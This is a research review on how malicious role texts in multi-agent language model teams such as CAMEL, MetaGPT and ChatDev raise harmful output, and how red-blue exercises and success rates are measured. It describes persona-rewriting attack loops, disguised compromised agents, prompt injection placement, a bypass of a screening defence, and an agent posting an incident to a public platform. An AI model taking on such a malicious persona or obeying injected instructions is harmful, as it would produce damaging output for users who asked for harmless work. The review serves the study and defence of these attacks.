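# Malicious roles in multi-agent language model systems and their effect on harmful output

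## How agent teams are given roles, and what counts as a harmful output

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models exchange messages to finish a task set by a person. Each model, called an agent, has its own job, such as planning, writing code or checking another agent's work. A short text at the start of the agent's input sets that job. Since 2023, developers have built such teams to write software, answer questions, assist with research and simulate groups of people.

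Ordinary text assigns an agent its job, so it can also assign a harmful one. A malicious persona is a role text that tells an agent to hold harmful traits or aims, often while keeping its normal duties. For example, a programmer agent may be told to keep programming but ignore the law. Researchers have measured how often teams with such agents produce harmful output, and their results range from no test cases to nearly all of them. The results vary partly because studies differ in which agent received the text, which other agents read its messages, and what the researchers counted as harmful.

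### From a language model to an agent with a role

Role assignment means giving an agent its job, character and limits through a system prompt before the conversation starts. Chat models generate text from a series of messages, the first of which is the system prompt, normally written by whoever built the application rather than the person using it. The system prompt doesn't change the model itself, so two agents can run on the same backbone model (the underlying language model, such as GPT-3.5) and differ only in the text they read first. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent profile" and "system prompt" interchangeably, and describes an agent as a backbone model plus a profile plus the tools it can call.

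CAMEL, an open-source framework from 2023, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Li, Hammoud and colleagues, in *CAMEL*, give one system prompt to each of two models. One becomes the assistant agent, A. The other becomes the user agent, U, which stands in for the person who would normally type the requests. At each turn U reads the conversation so far, M, and writes an instruction, I. Then A reads the same conversation plus the new instruction and writes a solution, S:

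```
Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)
Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)
Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ (Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)
```

The last line affects safety because it adds both new messages to the record, which both agents read on the next turn. A harmful suggestion made at turn three is therefore still part of the input at turn ten. The same scheme extends to larger teams once the developer sets which agents can message which others, a pattern known as the team's topology.

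Role texts contain much more than a job title. CAMEL's prompt for the assistant names both roles, forbids the assistant to give instructions and fixes the format of its replies. It also tells the assistant to decline any instruction it cannot carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons, and to explain why. Li and colleagues added this clause to prevent the agent from producing harmful or illegal material. Some of the team's protection is therefore in the same editable text as the job description, and the rest comes from the backbone model's training. Anyone who can rewrite the text can delete the clause or reverse it.

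### One request, three teams

Suppose a person asks for a small program to draw pictures with.

In CAMEL, a person supplies an idea and picks two roles, such as a Python programmer as the assistant and an illustrator as the user. Another agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a concrete assignment. In Li and colleagues' example, "a trading bot" became a bot that scans social media for opinions about a stock and trades on them. The person then has nothing more to do. The illustrator agent might first tell the programmer agent to install a graphics library, then to open a window with a blank canvas. The programmer agent answers each instruction with code and asks for the next. The chat ends when the illustrator agent writes an agreed end marker. The software also stops the chat if the illustrator agent gives no instruction for three rounds, if the programmer agent starts giving instructions,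 if either agent reaches its length limit, or after 40 messages. Nobody else reads the code unless the operator adds a critic, which can be a person or another agent.

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, replaced this open chat with paperwork. Their simulated company has five roles in a fixed order, and each role has a profile that gives its name, goal and constraints. They use the drawing program as their own worked example:

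- The product manager writes a requirements document with user stories and a survey of competing products.
- The architect turns that document into a list of files, data structures and interfaces.
- The project manager splits the design into tasks.
- The engineer writes the code, runs it, and repairs it in up to three further attempts.
- The quality assurance engineer writes tests for it.

Agents publish their documents to a shared pool and subscribe to the kinds their roles require. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived. The architect mainly reads the product manager's requirements and has little use for the tester's reports. The sample documents in the paper's appendix describe a colour meter, apparently by mistake, but the order of work is still clear.

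*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again has agents work through conversation, but in short chats. It models a virtual software company that designs, codes and tests a program, with each phase split into subtasks. Every subtask is a chat between two agents, an instructor and an assistant, whose system prompts follow CAMEL's pattern. For the drawing program, a chief executive agent and a chief technology agent would first settle what the program should do. A programmer agent would write and complete the code, a reviewer agent would look for faults in it, and a tester agent would run it and report the errors. A subtask ends after two rounds that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds at most. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, without the discussion that led to it.

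The final version of the ChatDev paper describes three phases, but *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) describes a fourth, documentation, which produces a user manual. Studies that attack ChatDev phase by phase often include this phase. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles: chief executive officer, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester.

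CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT differ in which text each agent reads. In CAMEL, both agents read everything. In ChatDev, an agent reads its current chat and the solutions from earlier chats. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shadows in the Code* that ChatDev sends the user's original request to the whole team, whereas MetaGPT gives it only to the first agent. The later agents in MetaGPT work from documents that other agents wrote.

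Qian and colleagues tested how much roles matter on harmless tasks by deleting them from every agent's system prompt. ChatDev's quality score, which multiplies completeness, executability and match with the request, fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, and the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Removing any other component they tested did not cause as large a drop. The programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them, but otherwise defaulted to command-line programs, which would be unsuitable for a task such as drawing. The test used GPT-3.5 and did not involve malicious roles, but it shows that a few words in a system prompt can change what the whole team produces.

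ChatDev and MetaGPT have both changed since those papers. ChatDev's project page dates version 2.0 to 7 January 2026 and places the virtual company in a maintenance branch. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* presents the new version as a general platform on which users assemble agent teams without writing code, and OpenBMB's *Releases* page lists a later version, 2.1.0. DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, has turned to commercial products. According to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms, DeepWisdom leads China's push into vibe coding*, it sold a role-based coding product named MGX and followed it on 13 January 2026 with Atoms, which Atoms' site describes as built on MetaGPT. As of May 2026, MetaGPT's open-source code had not changed since 21 January, according to Beam's tracker page *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026). Experiments on the 2023 versions therefore test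 designs that their makers have largely replaced, though the successors still give agents roles.

### Who can place a malicious role

The operator, the person or firm that writes the configuration, can give an agent a malicious role without attacking the system. The listing for ChatDev's current package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, documents a system prompt setting that overrides the role in the configuration file, so one line can change an agent's role. An operator, or an employee with access to the file, might do this on purpose.

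Agents are harder to monitor when other companies supply them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which companies each produce agents for their own speciality and customers combine them, with nobody controlling the whole. A customer may see an agent's work without seeing its system prompt. Huang and colleagues also built AutoTransform, a tool that makes it easy to disguise a malicious agent. A language model reads an agent's profile and extracts its task, lists ways to get that task wrong that other agents would overlook, and rewrites the profile to include these errors while keeping the agent's original functions. This produces a compromised agent, which is a member of an otherwise normal team that has a malicious persona or a hidden harmful task.

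An outsider who owns neither the team nor any agent in it may also find a way to change the role text. He et al. point to new protocols, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents from different sources join a common system. They name weak authentication of profiles and fake agent credentials as weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. An outsider who cannot reach the role text may still alter the messages between agents. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a message, document or tool result, and it leaves the role unchanged.

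He et al. tested prompt injection on a two-agent banking team, with GPT-5-mini as planner and either GPT-5-mini or the smaller GPT-5-nano as executor. Hostile text succeeded in 87% to 92% of cases when it entered with the planner's task, in about 96% when it entered after the executor had finished, and in at most 11% when it entered between the planner and the executor. Where the text entered affected the success rate far more than the size of the executor's model did.

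In most experiments on malicious roles, the researchers edit the system prompt themselves and measure what follows. The results show the damage done once an operator, supplier or outsider has gained access, but not how often that would happen.

All of these cases differ from that of a malicious user who faces normal agents. Wang and colleagues make the distinction precise by moving the same hostile text from one place to another:

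```
malicious user:      software = team(request + hostile text)
compromised agents:  software = team′(request),
                     where each agent′ = agent + hostile text
```

When a user is malicious and wants the harm, the protection is the agents' willingness to refuse. When agents are compromised, the user has asked for something harmless, such as a body-mass calculator, and is the likely victim of anything harmful the program also does. Protection then has to come from the remaining agents or from someone who inspects the product. A team could do well against one threat and badly against the other, so its results against malicious users are weak evidence of how it would handle malicious roles.

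### What the success rate counts

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. An attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack produced an outcome the study counts as harmful. Every study sets its own rule for what counts, so the rate is not a standard measure.

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evil Geniuses*, scored the same replies on three measures: whether the agent failed to refuse explicitly, whether the reply contained some harmful behaviour, and whether it set out the harmful behaviour in full. The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. In their test of single models, GPT-3.5 failed to refuse more often than GPT-4 (89% against 61%), but GPT-4 gave more fully harmful replies (21% against 15%), so a larger share of GPT-4's non-refusals were fully harmful. The non-refusal rate also includes replies that are vague, wrong or useless to an attacker.

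For teams that write software, Wang and colleagues count a success when the finished program contains malicious behaviour that can run. GPT-4o makes that judgement, and it agreed with human evaluators in 86% of cases on average. That level of agreement is tolerable for measuring large effects, but a difference of a few percentage points between two teams is weak evidence that they differ. Their "reject rate" combines cases in which agents refused with cases in which they delivered a harmless program, so a high rate can come from agents that never objected but failed to build the malicious part.

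Huang and colleagues measure how much a team's score on tasks such as programming and translation falls when faulty agents introduce errors. They do not count harmful outputs. Errors matter, but a wrong translation should be counted separately from a program that steals passwords.

Teams add a further choice that single models do not pose: whose behaviour counts? He and colleagues call for measures at the level of the individual agent as well as the whole system. A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose that each of *n* agents complies with a harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each refuses with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one complies with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. All of them comply with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3 and the team sizes of the three frameworks, the results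 are:

| Number of agents | At least one complies | All comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single model) | 30% | 30% |
| 2 (CAMEL) | 51% | 9% |
| 5 (MetaGPT) | 83% | 0.24% |
| 7 (ChatDev) | 92% | 0.02% |

The agents in every row are equally compliant. Larger teams would look much more dangerous to a researcher who counts any harmful act by any agent, but almost perfectly safe to one who requires every agent to take part.

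Real agents read one another's messages, so independence is only a reference case. If all the agents in a team always acted alike, both columns would show 30% at every team size. Agents' influence on one another can also change *p* itself. The models tested in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) carried out malicious commands from a fellow agent even where they had resisted the same commands from a human user. Tian and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which one agent's compliance sets off the others. According to He and colleagues, most existing frameworks let agents act on incoming messages without any check, which leaves little to stop harmful behavior from spreading.

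A reviewer agent may also remove what a compromised programmer agent wrote, so the finished program can be clean even when an agent misbehaves in almost every run. The any-agent figure rises with team size even when roles have no effect, so comparing one model with a team of seven cannot by itself show that a malicious role caused the harm. Showing that requires running the same team on the same tasks with and without the malicious text.

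## How red-blue exercises are set up for agent teams

In a red-blue exercise, one side attacks a system and the other defends it over repeated rounds. The terms come from computer security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as an authorised group that imitates what a real adversary could do to an organisation. The blue team defends the organisation's systems, typically for a significant period and under realistic working conditions, and a neutral white team referees. The red team's attacks should also show the organisation which defences work. NIST's entry *red team exercise* gives the overall aim as a comprehensive assessment of an organisation's security.

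In a red-blue exercise with a team of language model agents, the red side writes the malicious role text or the hostile message. The blue side strengthens the other agents' instructions, filters their messages or inspects what the team produces. A referee, which can be a person or an automated system, decides whether an output is harmful. Researchers often act as all three themselves, using language models for much of the work, and some exercises called red-blue leave one out.

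### The Evil Geniuses loop

Tian and colleagues built a team of three agents, named Evil Geniuses like their paper, that writes malicious role texts automatically. A usable text has to make the target agent comply with harmful requests while keeping enough of the original job for the agent to work with its teammates. A programmer agent that no longer acts like a programmer could break the team's conversation before it did any harm. The loop runs as follows:

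1. The writer reads an existing role text and rewrites it as a harmful one that keeps the original speciality.
2. The reviewer checks that the new text is clear and still fits the role.
3. The tester gives the new text to an agent in the target framework, sends it a harmful question and checks whether the attack worked.
4. If either check fails, the draft and both responses go into a shared record, and the writer tries again.

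The loop stops as soon as a draft passes both checks, or at a fixed round limit. In symbols:

```
Wₜ = writer(Mₜ)
success if   Dₛ(reviewer(Wₜ)) = 1  and  Dₕ(tester(Wₜ)) = 1
otherwise    Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ (Wₜ, reviewer(Wₜ), tester(Wₜ))
```

Mₜ is the record at round *t*, and Wₜ is the draft. The record starts as the original role text. Dₛ and Dₕ are the tests for suitability and harm, and each gives 1 for a pass. At the round limit, the algorithm outputs its latest draft even if that draft has just failed, so getting a finished role text doesn't show that the text works.

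The same loop is used for two kinds of attack. In a system-level attack, the writer changes the shared description of the team or company that all agents see. In an agent-level attack, it changes the role text of individual agents, altering their personality but keeping their core function.

Tian and colleagues tested the texts on language models outside any team, using AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Agent-level texts initially avoided an explicit refusal on 39.62% of requests, and further rounds raised that to 97.50%. System-level texts started higher, at 45.96%, but reached only 88.65%.

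### What each agent adds to the attack

To see which of the three agents mattered, Tian and colleagues reran the agent-level attack with parts of the loop removed. They print only percentages, so the fractions below are the ones that fit them:

| Version of the loop | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-4 alone | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer only | 52.88% (275/520) | 37.50% (27/72) | 40.28% (29/72) |
| Without the tester | 54.17% (39/72) | 44.44% (32/72) | 47.22% (34/72) |
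| Without the reviewer | 93.06% (67/72) | 61.11% (44/72) | 76.39% (55/72) |
| All three | 97.50% (507/520) | 68.06% (49/72) | 93.06% (67/72) |

The GPT-3.5 column appears to mix two test sets. Tian and colleagues label the whole table as results on their own 72-question dataset. No whole number of questions out of 72 gives 52.88% or 97.50%, but both figures correspond to whole numbers of AdvBench's 520 requests. The other two figures fit 72 but not 520. Tian and colleagues also link the 97.50% to AdvBench elsewhere in the paper. Differences within the column are unreliable because the questions changed along with the loop. The ChatDev column doesn't have this problem, and every figure in the GPT-4 column fits 72.

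On ChatDev, the tester adds the most. Adding only the reviewer to the writer increased the number of questions answered without a refusal by five out of 72, which could be chance. When the tester was already present, adding the reviewer increased it by twelve on ChatDev but only five on GPT-4 alone. This pattern supports the idea that a role text has to suit the team as well as overcome the model's refusals, though each figure comes from a single run. The table counts only non-refusals, so it can't show which agent makes the replies more harmful.

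The tester tells the writer what failed, and it also lets the loop discard failed drafts and keep trying. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. If each draft had an independent 40.28% chance of success on every question, which is the writer's rate on ChatDev, at least one of five drafts would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.4028)⁵, or about 92%, of questions. That almost matches the full loop, without any feedback. Real questions differ in difficulty, so retries without feedback would probably gain less. To separate the two effects, the experiment would also need to test a writer that gets as many tries as the full loop but no feedback.

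The same gap affects published comparisons of attacks on single models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that sampled 392 responses per question for one attack, scored the most promising, and compared the result with a single response per question for a rival attack. Repeated sampling alone can produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. When they put unmodified questions to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model.

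### An exercise with no blue team

Tian and colleagues describe their loop as a red-blue exercise with attack and defence interactions among the agents, but by NIST's definition it has only a red side. The reviewer rejects drafts to make the attack fit its target better. Nobody strengthens ChatDev between rounds, and the backbone model's refusals stay the same. "Automated red-teaming", in which models write and refine attacks against a fixed target, would be a more accurate name. The results show what a persistent attacker can get from a team that never responds, but they provide little evidence about a team whose operator notices the attack and changes something.

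In other projects the defender does adapt. In *Evo-MARL* (2025), an attacking module keeps mutating and selecting hostile prompts while the team's working agents learn to resist them through reinforcement learning. The training imitates the spread of an attack by inserting the hostile text into each subsequent agent's response. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) first trains the attackers on known methods, so that the defenders don't spend the early rounds on trivial attacks, and then trains both sides together. Because both sides change during training, these schemes are closer to a real contest but harder to compare with a test on a fixed set of role texts.

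A defender can also adapt without changing the model. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) instead changes the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls how it acts. The method first searches for stronger harnesses on a fixed benchmark, then evolves attacks that expose the remaining weaknesses, and finally uses the verified attacks to improve the harness again.

Even with a real blue team, an exercise can overstate how well the defence works, because the target model may refuse attacks on its own. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena where any attacker can face any defender over a shared target model. In each round the defender may block the attack, rewrite it or filter the target's reply. If the defender blocks an attack, the arena still sends it to the target and scores the undelivered reply to measure how strong the attack was. The arena also records whether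 the defender or the target's own refusal ended the round. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the target refused every time.

The choice of target model can affect the result more than the attacker or the defender does. With the weakest defence, Shen and colleagues measured attack success of 0% against one target model and 70% against another. Their arena so far has one attacker, one defender and one target, so it doesn't cover how harm spreads between agents. Separating the effect of the defence from the target's own refusals would matter more in a team, where several agents can each refuse.

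### Where the attack enters

Designers of these exercises also have to choose which agents to compromise. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) make each agent in a team hostile in turn. The hostile agent keeps its role and tries to get a teammate to carry out a specified harmful action. The researchers exclude cases where the hostile agent could carry out the action alone, such as when a hostile messaging agent's goal is to have a harmful message sent. This design can show which positions in a team are dangerous. However, the main success rate counts an action as successful if at least one placement of the hostile agent achieved it, so it measures whether a well-placed attacker could succeed. The average over all placements, which the paper reports separately, is a better estimate of how often an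 attacker who can't choose the position would succeed.

Wang and colleagues compromise phases of work instead of individual agents. They divide software development into design, coding and testing, and compromise each phase alone, each pair, and all three together. This gives seven configurations, whereas testing every combination of seven individual agents would require 127. However, a result for the coding phase doesn't show which agent in it caused the harm. The main results on compromised agents use the most effective configuration, so they describe the worst of the seven cases.

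The exercises also pair each attack with a defence on the opposite side. A protective instruction goes into the user's request if the agents are compromised, or into the agents' role texts if the user is malicious. This lets a reader compare the same team with and without protection, but a single pairing doesn't test how the attacker would respond to the defence.

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a defence can weaken when an attack is adapted to it. GPT-4, used to screen incoming text, detected 95.0% of attacks on dangerous tasks, but only 6.2% after the researchers added a simple prompt designed to get past the screen. The paper's "doctor" defence resembles the Evil Geniuses loop in reverse. A questionnaire tests each agent for harmful traits before it acts, a doctor agent rewrites the role text of any agent that scores badly, and the test repeats until the score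 is low enough. Running both loops against each other would be much closer to a red-blue exercise in the security sense.

Human testers find failures that nobody thought to script. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break a group of agents over two weeks. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one clear case. They did not try to estimate how often these failures happen, so their case studies do not provide a success rate.

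People and automated tools can also work together. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker personas, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, to vary the hostile prompts that a model writes. The malicious personas in this report, by contrast, belong to the agents under attack. In a study with 11 practitioners, the tool's suggestions led participants to attacks they would not have thought of. Participants were also more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote the persona in the first person.

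### What a sound exercise records

An exercise needs a baseline in which the agents keep their original role texts. Tian and colleagues report no baseline, but Zhang and colleagues do, and the rate of dangerous behavior in it is not always close to zero. When they tested AutoGen, another framework for agent teams, on dangerous tasks with its normal roles, at least one agent did something dangerous in 31.2% of tasks.

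Exercises also need repeated runs. Shen and colleagues ran one pairing of attacker, defence and target three times and got attack success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so the second run alone would have made the defence look perfect. Nöther and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and report standard errors. The record should also include the number of tries per question and the exact models. Shen and colleagues' platform didn't store which model served as the target, so they had to work it out afterwards from request logs.

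A judge needs checking against people, separately for each condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the reason in a formula. Let *a* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes:

```
expected reported rate = h·a + f·(1 − a)
```

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. A malicious persona could easily cause such a gap, since it changes the tone of an agent's replies as well as their content. Checking for specific actions is more reliable where it is possible. Nöther and colleagues found that a rule that searched the tool-use record for the harmful action agreed with human evaluators in 98% of 100 sampled cases, compared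 with 80% for a language model judge. The model often counted attacks as failures when they had succeeded in a slightly different way from the one specified.

The environment should be sealed, and running agents on a separate machine is not enough to do this. Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on an isolated virtual machine but allowed it to use outside services. One agent, asked to summarise its previous day and post about it, posted an account of an incident to Moltbook, a public social platform for agents. Nöther and colleagues avoid this by emulating every tool, so a harmful purchase or message affects nobody. Emulation loses some of the unexpected behaviour of a live system, but it is safer when the agents have instructions to do harm.

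Finally, an exercise should measure normal work, because a team that refuses every task would pass any safety test. *Evolution Under Fire* rejects changes that look safer only because the agent completes fewer tasks. *OpenART* (2026) includes this check in each test scenario by combining a harmless task with hidden conditions for doing it safely. Nöther and colleagues ran 500 episodes per environment with no hostile agent to see whether their own defence, an agent that monitors messages, made normal work worse. A language model judge rated the work at 3.67 out of 5 with the monitor and 3.56 without it, a difference they did not consider significant.

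## Comparing single models with CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian and colleagues also tested whether a team of agents is easier to attack than a single model. They wrote one attack by hand and ran it against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the three frameworks. ChatDev gave fully harmful answers to 40.28% of their questions, compared with 15.28% for GPT-3.5 on its own. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the experiment can't show that the extra agents caused it, because the framework, the wording of the attack and the form of the answers also changed. The paper also reports no run in which the teams kept their original roles.

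### One template attack on six targets

The handwritten system-level attack builds on a widely copied prompt that instructs a chatbot to play a character who never refuses. Tian and colleagues replaced the character with a company whose staff all answer every request, however dangerous or illegal, and adapted the wording to each framework.

Tian and colleagues used AdvBench and a smaller set of their own. Many AdvBench requests repeat one another, so for the smaller set they removed repeats, sorted the questions into ten categories and added new questions. They then added two categories about AI: attacks on machine learning models and AI rebellion. The category counts in their appendix add up to 72 questions, with ten on malicious code and five to seven in each of the other eleven categories.

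They measured only non-refusal on AdvBench. For their own questions, they also counted partly and fully harmful answers, but did not state whether people or a language model graded them. They counted an attack as a failure if it had not worked within five conversational steps.

The numbers in brackets are the counts out of 72 that fit the published percentages:

| Target | Agents | No refusal, AdvBench | No refusal, own questions | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
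|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 95.19% | 88.89% (64) | 41.67% (30) | 15.28% (11) |
| CAMEL, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 96.92% | 94.44% (68) | 34.72% (25) | 29.17% (21) |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 97.31% | 98.61% (71) | 47.22% (34) | 31.94% (23) |
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 100.00% | 98.61% (71) | 51.38% (37) | 40.28% (29) |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 56.15% | 61.11% (44) | 30.55% (22) | 20.83% (15) |
| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 7 | 81.92% | 87.50% (63) | 43.06% (31) | 38.89% (28) |

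Non-refusal counts are of little use for judging the GPT-3.5 teams, because GPT-3.5 alone answered 64 of the 72 questions without refusing, so no team could add more than eight. GPT-4 alone refused more often, which left more room for a difference. Using GPT-4 in ChatDev raised non-refusals from 44 to 63 on these questions and from 292 to 426 on AdvBench requests.

The headline rate does not show how much more often ChatDev and CAMEL gave complete harmful answers than GPT-3.5 alone. A fully harmful answer presumably also counts as partly harmful, since it contains everything a partial one does. On that reading, GPT-3.5 alone gave something harmful on 30 questions and complete details on 11 of them. ChatDev gave something harmful on 37 questions, only seven more, but complete details on 29 of them, 18 more. CAMEL gave something harmful on 25 questions and complete details on 21 of them. CAMEL's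 total of 25, lower than that of GPT-3.5 alone, contradicts the paper's statement that agents scored higher than GPT-3.5 on both harm measures.

A shift towards complete answers fits how these frameworks work. A single model stops after one reply, whereas CAMEL's user agent keeps asking for the next step until the task is finished. This is useful for ordinary work, but it would also lead a team to complete a harmful answer that a single model leaves vague.

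Tian and colleagues also suggest that more advanced models could produce more harmful information, because the share of ChatDev's non-refused answers that were fully harmful was higher on GPT-4 (28 of 63, or 44%) than on GPT-3.5 (29 of 71, or 41%). That difference is too small to support the suggestion.

### How much of the gap could be chance

With 72 questions, a few different answers can move a rate by several percentage points. The usual rough calculation for the gap between ChatDev and GPT-3.5 alone is:

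```
gap            = 29/72 − 11/72 = 0.25
standard error = √(0.403 × 0.597/72 + 0.153 × 0.847/72) ≈ 0.072
95% interval   = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.072 ≈ 0.11 to 0.39
```

The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the gap. The same method gives these intervals for the other comparisons of fully harmful answers:

| Comparison | Gap in questions | Gap in points | Rough 95% interval |
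|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev and GPT-3.5 alone | 18 | 25.0 | 11 to 39 |
| MetaGPT and GPT-3.5 alone | 12 | 16.7 | 3 to 30 |
| CAMEL and GPT-3.5 alone | 10 | 13.9 | 0.5 to 27 |
| ChatDev on GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone | 13 | 18.1 | 3 to 33 |
| ChatDev and MetaGPT | 6 | 8.3 | −7 to 24 |
| MetaGPT and CAMEL | 2 | 2.8 | −12 to 18 |

The formula assumes two separate samples of questions, but every target received the same 72. With repeated questions, the uncertainty depends on how many questions had different outcomes for the two targets, and the paper gives only totals. These totals still put limits on the interval. If ChatDev gave fully harmful answers to all 11 questions on which GPT-3.5 did, the two differed on 18 questions and the interval narrows to about 15 to 35 points. If there was no overlap, they differed on 40 questions and the interval widens to about 9 to 41 points, which still excludes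 zero.

CAMEL's lead over GPT-3.5 alone is less certain. With no overlap, its interval would run from about −1 to 29 points. The data don't distinguish CAMEL from MetaGPT, whatever the overlap. The values in the four GPT-3.5 rows rise with team size, from one agent to seven, but the data don't establish that order. They do support the claim that ChatDev gave more fully harmful answers under this attack than either model alone.

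These intervals cover only chance variation in which questions went into the test, not variation between repeated runs or any difference in how a grader treats a working program and a paragraph of advice.

### Which roles and phases let the attack in

Tian and colleagues then turned to the role texts that their automated loop had written, and used ChatDev on GPT-3.5 to compare places of attack. The counts in brackets are again out of 72:

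| Where the malicious text went | No refusal | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System-level attack** | 98.61% (71) | 51.38% (37) | 40.28% (29) |
| Design phase only | 90.28% (65) | 48.61% (35) | 34.72% (25) |
| Coding phase only | 73.61% (53) | 37.50% (27) | 23.61% (17) |
| Testing phase only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documentation phase only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Agent-level attack** | 93.06% (67) | 36.11% (26) | 27.78% (20) |
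| Chief product officer only | 80.56% (58) | 34.72% (25) | 20.83% (15) |
| Chief executive officer only | 75.00% (54) | 29.17% (21) | 16.67% (12) |
| Chief technology officer only | 68.06% (49) | 26.39% (19) | 18.06% (13) |
| Programmer only | 6.94% (5) | 4.17% (3) | 1.39% (1) |
| Reviewer only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that system-level attacks are more effective than agent-level ones. The gap in fully harmful answers is nine questions, with a rough interval of −3 to 28 points, so the conclusion is plausible but not firm. On a single language model, agent-level attacks were more effective after several rounds of rewriting.

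The three figures in the system-level row are also identical to ChatDev's figures under the handwritten template, although the paper attributes them to different attacks. Either both attacks produced exactly 71, 37 and 29 successes, or the same results appear twice. If they appear twice, the comparison is between a handwritten system-level text and machine-written agent-level texts, and whether a person or a machine wrote the text could matter as much as the level.

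The differences between roles are much larger. ChatDev failed to refuse 58 questions when the chief product officer was malicious and five when the programmer was, but it refused every question when the reviewer was. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ChatDev's agents work in sequence, so an attack at the start affects every later step, while an attack near the end may come after earlier agents have already stopped. They also argue that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its rank, and compare this to human hierarchies.

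The order in which the agents work explains the table better than their rank does. The chief product officer outscored the higher-ranking chief executive, and the three executives had similar scores for fully harmful answers (15, 12 and 13). But ChatDev's executives also speak before the programmer and the reviewer, so separating the effects of rank and order would require a test in which a junior agent speaks first.

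The order of work does not fully explain the results. A malicious coding phase succeeded on 53 questions, so the normal design agents must have let at least that many through. A malicious programmer works in the same phase but succeeded on only five, possibly because a phase-level attack changes the setting for both agents in a ChatDev chat, while a malicious programmer still has a normal partner who can decline.

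A malicious reviewer may still be dangerous despite the zeros. Here the user's question is itself harmful, so if an earlier agent refuses it, the reviewer has nothing to review. The late phases matter more when the user asks for something harmless and an agent slips harmful code into the program. In that setting, Wang and colleagues found compromised coding and testing agents more dangerous than compromised design agents.

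### The domino effect

Tian and colleagues describe a domino effect, which they also call a butterfly effect, where compliance spreads from one agent to the rest. This happens either when an agent's malicious values gradually change those of its peers, or when an agent breaks a harmful job into smaller tasks that look less harmful, which the others then carry out. Tian and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example conversation from ChatDev's design phase.

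The example shows that such a sequence can occur, but not how often it occurs or whether the later agents would have refused without the earlier agent's message. The results for the template attack can't settle this either, because the template gave the instruction to comply directly to every agent, rather than through another agent's message.

The increase could also arise because more agents have more chances to give a harmful answer. If each agent independently gave fully harmful answers at GPT-3.5's single-model rate of 15.28%, the chance of at least one such answer would be 28% for two agents, 56% for five and 69% for seven. The measured rates were 29%, 32% and 40%, respectively. CAMEL's rate is close to the calculated one and the larger teams' rates are well below theirs, so the increase could occur without agents influencing each other.

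The results for single roles are better evidence. When only the chief product officer had a malicious persona, the team still gave 15 fully harmful answers, so the normal agents often failed to stop the harm. But the success rate measures the team's output, so it doesn't distinguish a normal agent that became willing to help from one that passed on its colleague's text without objecting.

A direct test would keep one agent, B, normal and control what it receives from another agent, A:

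```
influence of A on B = P(B complies | A's message complies)
                    − P(B complies | A's message refuses)
```

The researcher would have to write or insert A's message. Sorting existing conversations by what A did would mislead, because the questions A answers are probably also easier for B to answer.

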